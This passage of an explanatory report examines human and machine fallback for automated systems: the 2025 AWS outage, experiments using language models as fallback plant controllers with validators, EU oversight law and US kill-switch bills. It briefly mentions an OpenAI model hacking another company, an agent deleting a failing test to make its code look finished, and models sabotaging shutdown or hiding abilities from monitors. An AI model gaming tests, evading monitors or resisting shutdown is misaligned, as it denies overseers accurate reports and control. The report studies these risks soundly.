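later changes = changes per day × days until somebody notices

If a codebase receives 20 changes a day and a fault goes unnoticed for five days, developers have 100 later changes to consider. At eight times the pace, they have 800. If some of those changes depend on the faulty one, developers who roll back must either lose good work or separate it from the fault by hand. Separating it requires them to understand the code, which the rollback was supposed to make unnecessary.

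### The AWS outage of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, had to take over from automation because it had left a system in a state that the automation could not repair. The automation was conventional software, not a learned model. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains the incident.

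DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it by looking up its address in DNS, the internet's directory. One AWS program regularly produced a new plan for these addresses, and three copies of a second program, running independently, applied the plans. Each copy checked only once, before it began, that its plan was newer than the one in place. That night one copy ran very late. By the time it reached DynamoDB's main address in northern Virginia, another copy had installed a newer plan there, and the slow copy overwrote it with the old one. The faster copy then deleted the old plan as out of date, which left the address blank and blocked all further updates.

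| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB's address disappears |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers identify the cause |
| 1:15 a.m. | They have repaired internal tools needed for the recovery |
| 2:25 a.m. | They have restored the address |
| 5:28 a.m. | New virtual servers begin to start again |
| 2:20 p.m. | The main disruption ends |

People fixed the original fault in 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption lasted almost 12 hours longer. While the database was unreachable, the system that manages AWS's physical machines lost its registrations with many of them. When the database returned, the system tried to renew them all, but there were so many that registrations expired before it could finish, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this. After several attempts, engineers cleared the queues by limiting the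 incoming work and restarting some of the managing computers.

A backlog then delayed the network settings for new servers. The servers went into service before their settings arrived, so automatic health checks repeatedly removed working equipment. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m.

Restoring an earlier version of the code would not have ended this outage, because the flaw had been in the software before that night and the damage was in live records and queues. The engineers had to work from the state the automation had left, and some of their own tools did not work at first, so the condition of independence was only partly met. They succeeded partly because servers already running stayed healthy, which gave them time, and partly because they understood the system well enough to improvise. AWS then switched off the address automation worldwide until it could correct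 the flaw.

A company whose staff had never understood the system would have been in a much worse position. *Epistemological Debt* (2026), a conceptual paper, uses its title to name the gap between what software does and what its maintainers can explain. According to the paper, the measures a company routinely watches do not show this gap, which "comes due at the moment of failure".

### Data and actions that a rollback leaves behind

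Even when the earlier code is sound, going back to it does not undo what the faulty version did. Suppose a university had been using the course app with the planted fault. Restoring the old code would stop new enrolments from vanishing, but students whose enrolments had already vanished would still have no place on the course, even though they had seen it on their list. Somebody would have to find them and decide what to do if the course was now full.

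The systems around a program may also have changed so that the old version no longer works with them, as happened when Knight Capital's staff went back to earlier code. An older program may also be unable to read records that a newer one saved in a different format. Restoring a backup of the data as well can solve that problem, but it erases the record of everything customers have done since the backup.

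These difficulties grow when an AI agent runs software as well as writing it. It may change records, send messages and place orders within minutes, and people outside the company may act on these before anybody notices a mistake. Without a separate record of the agent's actions, a developer who has read all its code may still not know what it has done. If the agent's account can delete backups or alter the version history, a single mistake could destroy both the working system and the means of restoring it. The company therefore needs to keep backups that the agent cannot change or delete, and to test them from time to time by restoring one.

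## An experiment that gives the operator's fallback role to a language model

If people struggle to take over from a machine, a second machine could do it instead, and its skills would not fade between emergencies. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) tested this idea on a simulated chemical plant. Alhazmi, who works for the Saudi chemical company SABIC, used general-purpose reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem at length before they answer. None was trained specifically for the job.

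### The simulated plant and the model's options

The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulation, derived from a real chemical process, that engineers have used since 1993 to compare control methods. The simulated plant has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor that recycles gas and a column that purifies the product, with 41 measurements and 12 valves or other inputs. The plant trips, or shuts down automatically, if the reactor gets too hot, its pressure reaches 3,000 kilopascals, or a vessel becomes too full or too empty.

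Alhazmi took a published control scheme for this plant and switched off the composition trims, which correct the mix of chemicals entering the reactor, and the override loops, which cut production as the plant approaches a limit. The basic loops that remained were the baseline, and the complete scheme was the reference.

The experiment had 13 scenarios. In five, the basic loops could handle the disturbance, so the right response was to do nothing. In another five, the pressure rose under the basic loops until the plant tripped. The last three required a change in the product that the basic loops could not deliver. Each scenario ran three times with different random noise in the measurements, for a total of 39 episodes of up to 48 simulated hours each.

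The software called the model when an alarm sounded and also made a routine check every two hours, up to 12 calls per episode. Each time, the model received a summary of the plant's state. It listed the alarms, the distance to each limit, the time left at the current trend, any readings that contradicted each other, and a forecast of what would happen if nobody acted. The model could try out an action on a simulator of the plant, though this simulator did not know the true disturbance. It then named a cause from a list of 12 and chose one of these actions:

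- change one of nine setpoints, within fixed ranges
- switch on the composition trims or the override loops
- start one of four prepared procedures, such as a 25% cut in production
- do nothing
- shut the plant down in an orderly way

The model could not move a valve directly. A separate program, the validator, checked the size and timing of each action the model proposed. For setpoint changes and for switching on the trims or overrides, it also ran the simulator six hours ahead, with and without the action. It rejected an action if, for example, the simulator predicted a trip that doing nothing would avoid. The model could then revise its proposal once.

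### Results and the case of too little reasoning

| Controller | Episodes within limits | Named the right cause at least once | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loops | 24 of 39 | – | – |
| Engineered reference | 39 of 39 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high effort (main model) | 39 of 39 | 85% | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low effort | 38 of 39 | 82% | $1.31 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 of 39 | 74% | $0.07 |
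| GLM-5.2 | 37 of 39 | 77% | $0.67 |

All 15 failures of the basic loops were trips, so the plant's automatic protection had worked. The models kept the plant running when it would otherwise have shut itself down. That is very valuable because stopping and restarting a plant is risky, but it is less valuable than preventing 15 accidents.

The main model also operated cautiously. In the dangerous scenarios, it ran one of the reactant feeds about 19% below the reference controller's rate, which reduced production but kept the pressure slightly further below its limit.

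At low effort, Sonnet-5 failed once, in the hardest of the dangerous scenarios, where the mix of reactants went wrong while the plant was producing more than usual. The model misdiagnosed the problem as a sticking valve. It switched on the override loops and kept adjusting setpoints, but the disturbance continued, and the product column overfilled and tripped the plant after 11.6 hours. At high effort, with the same noise, the model correctly identified the faulty mix and switched on the composition trims. It predicted that this would temporarily upset the vessel levels, so it cut production in stages until the trims took effect.

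More reasoning probably helped, since the two runs diverged at the diagnosis. But a language model can give different answers to the same question, and Alhazmi did not repeat the runs to see how often the model would fail at low effort. He reports the pair as one case and does not estimate the size of the effect.

GLM-5.2 caused a trip in a scenario where it should have done nothing. It mistook a passing disturbance for a compound fault and intervened until a vessel ran empty. The four model configurations intervened in 42 of the 60 episodes that needed no intervention, and only this one tripped the plant. Real plants have many more harmless disturbances than dangerous ones, and if the ratio were above about 60 to 1, a fallback with this record of 1 trip in 60 would cause more shutdowns than it prevented. The estimate is very rough, because it rests on one trip.

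### How much the model itself contributed

Alhazmi also tested a fixed table of rules with the same summary, actions and validator. It cut production when pressure became critical, switched on the trims and overrides when alarms persisted, and adjusted the matching setpoint when a level alarm sounded. The table kept the plant within limits as well as the main model did, but it named the right cause in only 2 of the 15 dangerous episodes, while the model named it in all 15.

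So the experiment does not show that keeping this plant running requires a reasoning model. Every dangerous scenario had a remedy that Alhazmi had switched off, and a few generic rules were enough to switch it back on. The rules hardly ever identified a cause, but they did better than Sonnet-5 at low effort in the scenario it failed, where it had settled on the wrong cause.

The model's advantage was in diagnosis, which helps the people who have to repair the fault. The scoring behind its 15 out of 15 was lenient, though, because an episode counted as correct if the model named the right cause on any of its calls. Its final diagnoses were less accurate, and an operator who receives three different explanations during an emergency cannot know which to believe.

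To test whether the validator was responsible for the main model's score, Alhazmi removed first the six-hour forecast and then every check. The model scored 39 out of 39 each time. With all the checks in place, the forecast had never blocked an action, and the simpler checks had rejected only three proposals, all at or barely over a limit. Alhazmi concludes that the decisions were essentially the model's own.

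That seems right for the main model, but the list of actions, which excluded the most dangerous moves from the start, stayed in place throughout. The model could also still test its ideas in the simulator. Alhazmi ran this comparison only with the model that needed the checks least. The validator rejected 27 of GLM-5.2's proposals, and nobody knows what they would have done to the plant.

Other experiments give the checks a larger role. *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026) tested language models in five scenarios, three of them from the Tennessee Eastman process. The models proposed unsafe actions in 10% to 70% of runs, depending on the scenario. Fixed checks against the plant's diagrams and a list of forbidden actions caught every unsafe proposal of the kinds they covered.

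In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) tested small language models on a simulated reactor and distillation column in 20 fault scenarios. Without help, the plant stopped in 18. The weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B, reduced this to 13 on its own and to 7 when fixed rules checked its authority, evidence and procedure. When a second copy of the same model reviewed its proposals instead, the plant stopped in 15. Each combination was run only once, so the difference between 13 and 15 may be chance, but the second copy clearly prevented fewer stops than the rules did.

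A bad action can be worse than none. In one *OperAItor* scenario, the drum that collects condensed liquid was leaking. An unchecked model lowered the drum's target level, which drained it faster, and the plant stopped after 23 minutes instead of 46.

CISA and its partner agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control, since they can produce plausible but false information. Alhazmi argues that the results contradict the view that such models are too unpredictable for such a role. The experiment is good evidence for a limited role, in which the model chooses from a vetted list and the automatic shutdown remains separate, but it gives no support for letting a model replace the shutdown.

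### The five conditions applied to a machine

Software has an obvious advantage in noticing problems in time, because its monitoring does not lapse after half an hour, but it still has to decide in time. Alhazmi's scenarios developed slowly. In one, the alarm sounded at 2.9 hours and the basic loops would have tripped the plant at about 6 hours. The simulation also allowed a fixed three minutes for each decision, however long the model actually took.

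The faults in *OperAItor* were much faster. When the pump that returns liquid to the top of the column failed, the plant stopped about seven minutes later. In a separate test, the monitoring software needed two minutes to confirm such a fault, which would leave about five minutes to respond. Mistral 7B took almost seven minutes per decision on average when a simulation checked its proposals, so it would have been too late. GPT-5 nano without a check took eight seconds. The results don't reflect this difference because the plant's clock was stopped while the models worked. The plant only needed the spare pump to be started, which an ordinary automatic rule can do instantly. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, accept that a language model is the wrong tool where a rule base already covers the problem or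 the plant needs a response within milliseconds.

The model's response to the plant depended on what engineers had put in the summary. At first the summary gave the product targets and measurements side by side, without the difference between them. In one scenario that called for a new product mix, the main model did nothing in all three runs, and the product ended up 13.6 percentage points off target. Once Alhazmi added the difference to the summary, the model corrected the mix every time. Operators in a real emergency often cannot count on accurate readings, but these scenarios included no artificial sensor faults, so the readings were accurate apart from noise.

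The scores for skill are encouraging, but the sample is small. Fifteen successes in a row rule out only failure rates above 18% with 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/15)), and the conventional failure rate for a human operator is 10%. The episodes were also three versions each of five scenarios, so they amount to fewer than 15 separate tests. The experiment had no comparison group of human operators, so its results don't establish whether the model did better or worse than a trained crew.

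The model took over a conventional plant whose basic loops still worked, and no learned optimizer had moved the plant to unfamiliar settings beforehand. This is easier than the takeover in the opening scene. A language model might do well in that harder case too, since it can run a simulator from any starting point, but nobody has tested this.

It is also unknown whether the model would shut down the plant when it should. In Alhazmi's test, every dangerous scenario was recoverable, an orderly shutdown counted as a failure, and no model ordered one. In four harder scenarios in *OperAItor*, the column's condenser lost most of its cooling, and Vyas and Mercangöz found that none of the single actions they evaluated would keep the plant within limits. A combination of actions might have worked, but a fallback facing such a case needs to recognize early that it may have to shut the plant down.

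### When the fallback shares the fault

Making a fallback AI independent of the optimizer is harder than it looks. Alhazmi's interlocks read the true state of the simulated plant, which no real instrument can do. In a real plant, the optimizer and the fallback AI might share a simulator or a faulty sensor, as the safeguards did in the column calculation. If engineers trained the optimizer on a simulator that is wrong about flooding in the column, and the validator uses the same simulator, the validator will approve the moves that caused the trouble. Alhazmi saw a milder version of this in the longer failures, when the simulator predicted that an action would be safe and the action later contributed to a trip. The validator also checked one action at a time, so it missed sequences of individually acceptable actions that were unacceptable together.

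A simple formula shows how quickly a shared cause uses up a good record. Let s be the share of the optimizer's failures whose cause also disables the fallback, and p₀ the chance that the fallback fails for reasons of its own:

p = s + (1 − s) × p₀

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fallback fails in 1 test out of 20, half the rate of 0.1 conventionally assumed for a person. If one optimizer failure in five has a cause that also makes the fallback fail, the fallback's real failure rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24, more than twice the conventional rate. Tests that break only the plant, and never the sensors or the simulator, would still give a rate of 0.05.

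The risk is more direct when the failed system is also a language model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared the wrong answers of 38 models on ten sets of test questions. It measured how similar two models were by compressing their writing together, since texts with shared patterns take up less space. On a scale where 0 means no more shared errors than chance, the most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the least similar 0.086. Choosing a dissimilar model as the fallback might therefore roughly halve the shared errors beyond chance, but would not eliminate them.

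Some evidence of shared errors is weaker than it looks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. But three forecasters who answered "50%" to everything would have identical errors, so part of the correlation may come from events that nobody could foresee. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree too much depends on the baseline for independence and on which models and questions the researcher includes. This evidence also comes from quiz and forecasting questions. Nobody has published how often two models make the same wrong move in the same plant emergency, which would be the useful figure for a plant.

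A fallback model in the cloud depends on the network and on the company that runs the model. Vyas and colleagues warn that such models may change without notice, and recommend using a fixed version and replaying recorded faults after every update.

They also provide for the model's failure by passing control to an engineered safety fallback after a set number of rejected proposals. An earlier design in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) hands over to "a conservative fallback policy or a human operator". If control passes to the operator, the old problem returns in a worse form. Suppose the column's optimizer drops out once every five years and the fallback AI handles nine dropouts in ten. The operator then has to take over about once in 50 years, which is longer than a career. When that happens, the operator has less time left and faces a case that neither the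 optimizer nor the fallback AI could handle. An automatic halt would be a better last step wherever the plant can stop safely.

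## The European duty of human oversight and the stop button

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes human fallback a legal duty for AI systems in "high-risk" uses, which include sorting job applicants, scoring credit and some work in water and power supply. Under Article 14, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organization that uses it the deployer. If European law applied to the column in Yokkaichi, Yokogawa would be the provider and ENEOS the deployer.

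### The five abilities in Article 14

The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider to supply the system in such a way that its overseers can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies
- (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
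- (c) interpret the output correctly
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it halt in a safe state

The article comes closest to the condition of timely notice in its provision on monitoring for anomalies, but it gives no figure for how early the notice must come. It also requires an understanding of the AI but not of the plant. An operator may know exactly which feeds an optimizer cannot handle without knowing how close the column is to flooding.

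It is odd to require awareness of automation bias, because knowing about a bias does not remove it. A warning in the manual will not help anyone watch a quiet display for longer than the half hour Bainbridge mentions. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act focuses on providers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also discuss how hard it would be to enforce a duty to raise awareness. An operator who watches four units alone at night will rely on the optimizer despite any training, and only the deployer can add a second person to the shift.

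Interpreting the controller's output correctly would have helped in the cooling trials, where a chiller setting that looked like a mistake was the controller's correction for a faulty sensor. But once an optimizer has switched itself off, it produces no output to interpret. The operator then needs to understand the state of the plant, which the article does not mention.

The right to override gives people authority but not skill. Operators have not always been sure they had that authority. At Yokkaichi, nervous operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the controller. If an operator decides not to use the optimizer, somebody or something else has to choose the settings, and Article 14 does not distinguish a takeover from a rollback. Reversing an output may also be impossible when the output is an action, since closing a valve does not bring back the water that has already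 gone through it.

The stop clause is better than a requirement for a plain kill switch because it calls for a halt "in a safe state", and the accidents at Chernobyl and Torrance show why that matters. However, the clause applies to "the system", which in Article 14 means the AI system. A switched-off optimizer is harmless in itself, even if the column it was running is about to flood. A court would probably read the clause more broadly, since Article 14 aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Even then, the article does not require anyone to show that the plant can reach a safe state from every operating point the AI may choose.

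None of the five abilities covers the condition of independence. Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to make a system robust, but providers do not have to use them.

Article 14 sets a specific rule for AI systems that identify people remotely, for example by their face. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border work. An inspector could check compliance with this rule quickly. The article has no comparable rule for the control room of a power grid.

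### Competence without a drill

Article 26 requires deployers, the companies that use a high-risk system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. This is the nearest the Act comes to the condition of skill. But the article specifies no takeover drills, no interval between drills and no time limit for operators to bring the process under control. Showing that operators are reliable takes dozens of successful takeovers, and the article does not explicitly require any.

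EU lawmakers have since weakened a related duty. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, companies must support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee "any specific level" of it.

McClune (2026) complains in the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you* that nobody specifies who the overseer is or how to enforce the duty. McClune describes companies that laid off experienced staff to pay for AI and then hired them back as contractors to supervise it, but gives no figures for how common this is.

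### Which water and power systems count

The duty covers only some industrial uses of AI. Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses, includes AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not list chemical plants, so the column in the opening scene falls outside it. The column's optimizer could still come under the Act if it were a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment, that needed an outside assessment.

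The 2026 amendment changed what counts as a safety component. Any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety counts, whatever its purpose. The amendment otherwise excludes AI used solely for the non-safety side of "performance optimisation", which seems to cover most learned optimizers. Whether an optimizer counts therefore depends on what happens when it fails. That is the right test, but the provider applies it first and has an interest in the result.

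The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which date from May, before the amendment, narrow the infrastructure category further, to organizations that a member state has formally identified as critical. They exclude the whole oil sector and safety components in nuclear power production but cover natural gas treatment, so a European counterpart of the Fadhili plant could be covered. Under the draft, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category just by adding a person to approve what the AI does. The draft also treats triggering a safe stop as a safety function, so a language model with that job in a covered gas or power plant would need its own human overseer.

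Under the draft, companies should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. This makes sense, but a company might then use the backup to keep its optimizer out of the high-risk category without having to prove under these rules that the backup works at the settings the optimizer tends to choose.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page draws fine distinctions. AI is high-risk if it looks for anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load, stability or shutdown, but not if it warns the control room of an impending outage, because that warning is only one precaution among several. AI that forecasts grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes, is also not high-risk, although the Commission accepts that bad forecasts could affect the grid's stability. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the Commission plans to adopt final guidelines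 by the end of 2026.

### The new dates and the unfinished standard

No water or power company has to comply with Article 14 yet. The amending regulation, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for Annex III systems, including those used in infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Machinery now follows its own sector's rules, to which the Commission must add matching requirements that apply by 2 August 2028.

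A system that is on the market or in use before the duties start stays exempt until somebody significantly changes its design. Once one unit is on the market, the company may go on selling others of the same type and model under the exemption. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption gives vendors a reason to launch a product before December 2027 and then avoid significant design changes. It is less clear how it applies to an optimizer that engineers train afresh for each plant.

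The European Union attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, records that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

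The standard on human oversight is still a draft. According to ISS, Serbia's standards institute, the drafters had earlier planned to cover oversight, logging and transparency in one document. The *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) page of DIN, the German standards body, shows that a separate draft on oversight came out on 7 August 2026 and was open for comment until 7 October. DIN describes it as mainly for organizations that put AI systems on the market or into service, and not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to tell a water company how often its operators should practise a takeover.

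### A compliance file for a water network

Suppose a learned optimizer runs the pumps that fill a town's water tank. It pumps at night, when electricity is cheap, and lets the tank run down during the day. If the level gets too low, pressure in the pipes falls and dirty water can seep in through cracks. Suppose also that the government has identified the water company as critical, and that the provider accepts that the optimizer is high-risk.

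The provider has to compile technical documentation that demonstrates compliance. It would describe the optimizer's purpose, how engineers trained and tested it, its accuracy, the risks they found and what they did about them, and the measures for human oversight. The water company would keep records of who oversees the optimizer on each shift and what training they have had. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. No outside body has to approve the documentation in advance, because biometric systems are the only Annex III use that can currently require that.

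The file would probably include a test of the stop button. When an operator presses it, the optimizer disconnects and the pumps stay as they are until somebody changes them. Say that engineers pressed it 20 times, always at about 10 a.m., and the town never lost pressure. That would look convincing, but the result depends on the time of day. With the pumps off, the time available is

time until pressure is unsafe = water above the minimum level ÷ water used per hour

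Let the full tank hold 6,000 cubic metres above the minimum level, and let the town use 500 an hour.

| Time of the stop | Water above the minimum | Time until pressure is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 7 a.m., tank just filled | 6,000 m³ | 12 hours |
| 10 a.m. | 4,500 m³ | 9 hours |
| 5 p.m., just before pumping resumes | 1,000 m³ | 2 hours |

Two hours is plenty if the operator can start the pumps from the control room. But the fault that made the operator press the button may also have cut the connection to the pumping station. Somebody then has to drive there, which might take three hours in a storm. Pressing the button in the evening leads to unsafe water, but all 20 tests were in the morning, when it leads to a safe state.

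The provider could fix this quite cheaply. If the optimizer always had to leave 3 × 500 = 1,500 cubic metres above the minimum, a halt would be safe at any hour of an ordinary day. On a hot day, when the town uses 800 an hour, the reserve would have to be 2,400. Either reserve would slightly reduce the company's savings on electricity. Better still, a float switch wired directly to the pumps could start them whenever the tank ran low. Under the draft guidelines, the switch might also take the optimizer out of the high-risk category. Article 14 allows either measure, since the provider can build safeguards into the system or specify some for the deployer to add, but it does not explicitly require the calculation that shows why they are needed.

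The file would also not show whether the operators could run the network themselves for a week. Before the optimizer, they kept the tank nearly full, so they have never had to decide which districts to supply from a nearly empty one. The company would have their training certificates, but unless it chose to hold drills, it would not know how long the operators take to restore the tank's level or how often they fail. The logs might record any real takeovers, but the company would not have to publish the logs.

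### Whether a duty of oversight helps

Some scholars think such duties can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies make flawed systems look legitimate, because an agency can point to the person meant to catch errors. Green would instead require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then submit its case to democratic review.

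A plant could go wrong in the same way if managers let an optimizer run a column closer to its limits because an operator is on duty, when the operator could not recover the column. But Green's demand for evidence is easier to meet in a plant than in the government decisions Green wrote about, such as those about defendants in court, where it may take years to find out that the overseer was wrong. A plant operator usually finds out about a mistake within hours, and a company can stage a takeover and time it.

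Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) discuss how to obtain such evidence in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* Checklists are simple but may not reveal whether oversight works, while experiments with real overseers are expensive and depend on the context. Most of the water company's file is a checklist. The company could run an experiment by pressing the stop button at 5 p.m. with the connection to the pumping station cut and a crew standing by at the pumps.

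*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) adds that regulators have no agreed measure of what is "safe enough". Process plants are better off here than most users of AI, because they already have target accident rates.

Baum and Laux mainly argue that people confuse two roles. Someone is part of a decision if it cannot be made without them, like the Yokkaichi operators in the six months when they typed in every setting. Someone corrects decisions if the machine carries on by default and they can step in, like the same operators after engineers connected the controller to the valves. A person who has to approve everything may approve it all without thinking, so the first role does not always give more control, although many people assume it does. Baum and Laux see oversight under Article 14 as a corrective role that requires a person who is systematically prepared to monitor and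 intervene and who can substantially reduce the risk.

If courts accepted this view, giving an untrained operator a stop button would not satisfy Article 14, and a company could best prove preparation by holding drills. But Baum and Laux propose general concepts and do not claim to settle what the Act's terms mean.

For actions too fast for anyone to correct, such as emergency braking, Baum and Laux suggest that people set limits in advance and revise them after seeing how the system behaves. The limits on the ENEOS and Google controllers are of this kind, as is a minimum level for the water tank.

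A defender of the Act can reply that lawmakers did not mean Article 14 to work alone. It particularly targets the risks that remain after the other requirements, which cover risk management, data, documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The European Commission's text also requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A 72-hour drill might suit a water network, but it would make no sense for software that sorts job applications, because the applications can wait in a queue after somebody presses stop. A law that covers both has to be general and leave the details to standards and guidance.

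That is a fair answer to the complaint about drills. But in the column calculation, a mediocre operator was enough only because the shutdown was independent of the optimizer, and Article 14 does not require independence. The Commission could fill this gap in the guidelines it must issue on applying Articles 8 to 15 and 26, by asking infrastructure companies to test a halt at the worst hour of the day with the AI's connections cut, and to keep timed records of their operators taking over.

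## American kill-switch proposals and the 2026 withdrawal of two models

European law calls for companies to prepare people to oversee an AI system, while American lawmakers have concentrated on whether a company can switch off its model and whether the government can make it do so. Before any such American law existed, the US government in effect forced Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for almost three weeks in June 2026. The proposals can therefore be compared with a real shutdown of general-purpose AI.

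### What the House bill would require

The best-known proposal before the U.S. Congress is the 15-page *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July, days after an OpenAI model under test hacked another AI company.

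The bill applies to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at cloud prices. It covers a company that runs such a system, offers it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. It exempts anyone who runs or provides a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. On a strict reading, the revenue test could leave out a company's newest model, which may have earned nothing the year before. The cybersecurity agency CISA, acting for the Secretary of Homeland Security, could correct this when it updates the definitions of covered companies and systems, which it would have to do within 90 days and then every year.

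A covered company would have to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop inference, the computation by which a model produces its output
- end users' access to the model
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the Secretary considers a risk
- shut the model down

None of these provides a replacement for the model. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and a graduated scheme for intervening. The scheme would start with slowing the model down or disabling one of its abilities and could end with shutting it down. It also includes a rollback, in which operations that depend on the model move to a backup system or an earlier version. But the bill requires the Secretary only to consider these matters, so the final rules could leave out backups. Article 14 of the European Act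 at least calls for a halt in a safe state.

The bill also does not explicitly require companies to test the switch. The Secretary would check by audit or inspection that a company had carried out an order, but only afterwards. Until then, a company could have a switch that nobody had ever tried, and it might fail when needed, as a shutdown valve can if it has rusted open.

### When the government could order a halt

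The Secretary could issue an order after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that one of these incidents had occurred:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
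- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

These incidents vary widely in seriousness. An AI agent that deletes a failing test to make its code look finished has arguably pursued an unintended goal, which would meet the definition of loss of control. This should not lead to a shutdown, because the government's response would have to be proportionate. But the company would have to report the incident within 15 days of learning of it, and a company whose customers run millions of agents might have many such incidents to report. The bill excludes events during structured testing, but it is unclear whether the exclusion would still apply once a test affected outsiders.

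A company must comply with an order as soon as practicable. It must preserve its operating records and the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. It must also tell users, as far as practicable, about the order and how it might affect them. Users therefore have no right to be told anything before the order is issued, and by then the company may already be switching the model off. For users whose work cannot safely stop, this does not meet the condition of timely notice.

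The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions, such as disobeying an order. The smallest company the bill covers earns $500 million a year from its models, or about $1.4 million a day, so defying an order could cost it about 15 times its daily revenue. For a company earning $50 billion a year, the same penalty would be about 15% of daily revenue, and paying might be cheaper than obeying. The government could also go to court to enforce the order.

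The bill was introduced in the House as H.R. 9917, according to the official record of the U.S. Congress. It was still a proposal in mid-November, when *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) mentioned it alongside a Senate bill, S. 5417, and a bill from Representative Thomas Kean. All three would require kill switches. They will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

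### California's version

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) on 18 September. It gave a state agency until 16 November to advise on changes to the state's AI safety laws, including a kill switch for the most advanced models. An independent organization would verify "on an ongoing basis" that the switch works. Kuang reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) that Newsom vetoed a bill containing a similar idea in 2024.

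The agency's recommendations came out on 18 November. As summarized in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would require companies to have independently verified procedures for shutting down their models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also set a cap in advance on the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

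Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the state would use its shutdown power if a company refused to act. Developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut those systems down, and would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days. The recommendations also suggest that state officials might choose which auditor evaluates each company. At a state hearing in October, an employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had said that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies.

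California improves on the House bill mainly by requiring a demonstration. A company that has to show its shutdown working is likely to discover a missing procedure beforehand, which Knight Capital failed to do. But the independent organizations still need the state's approval, and the agency has until 1 May 2027 just to publish how they can apply. The order also addressed only whether the switch works, not what the model's customers would do after someone used it.

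The recommendations are not law. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to enact "real shutdown authority".

### Where to cut off an AI system

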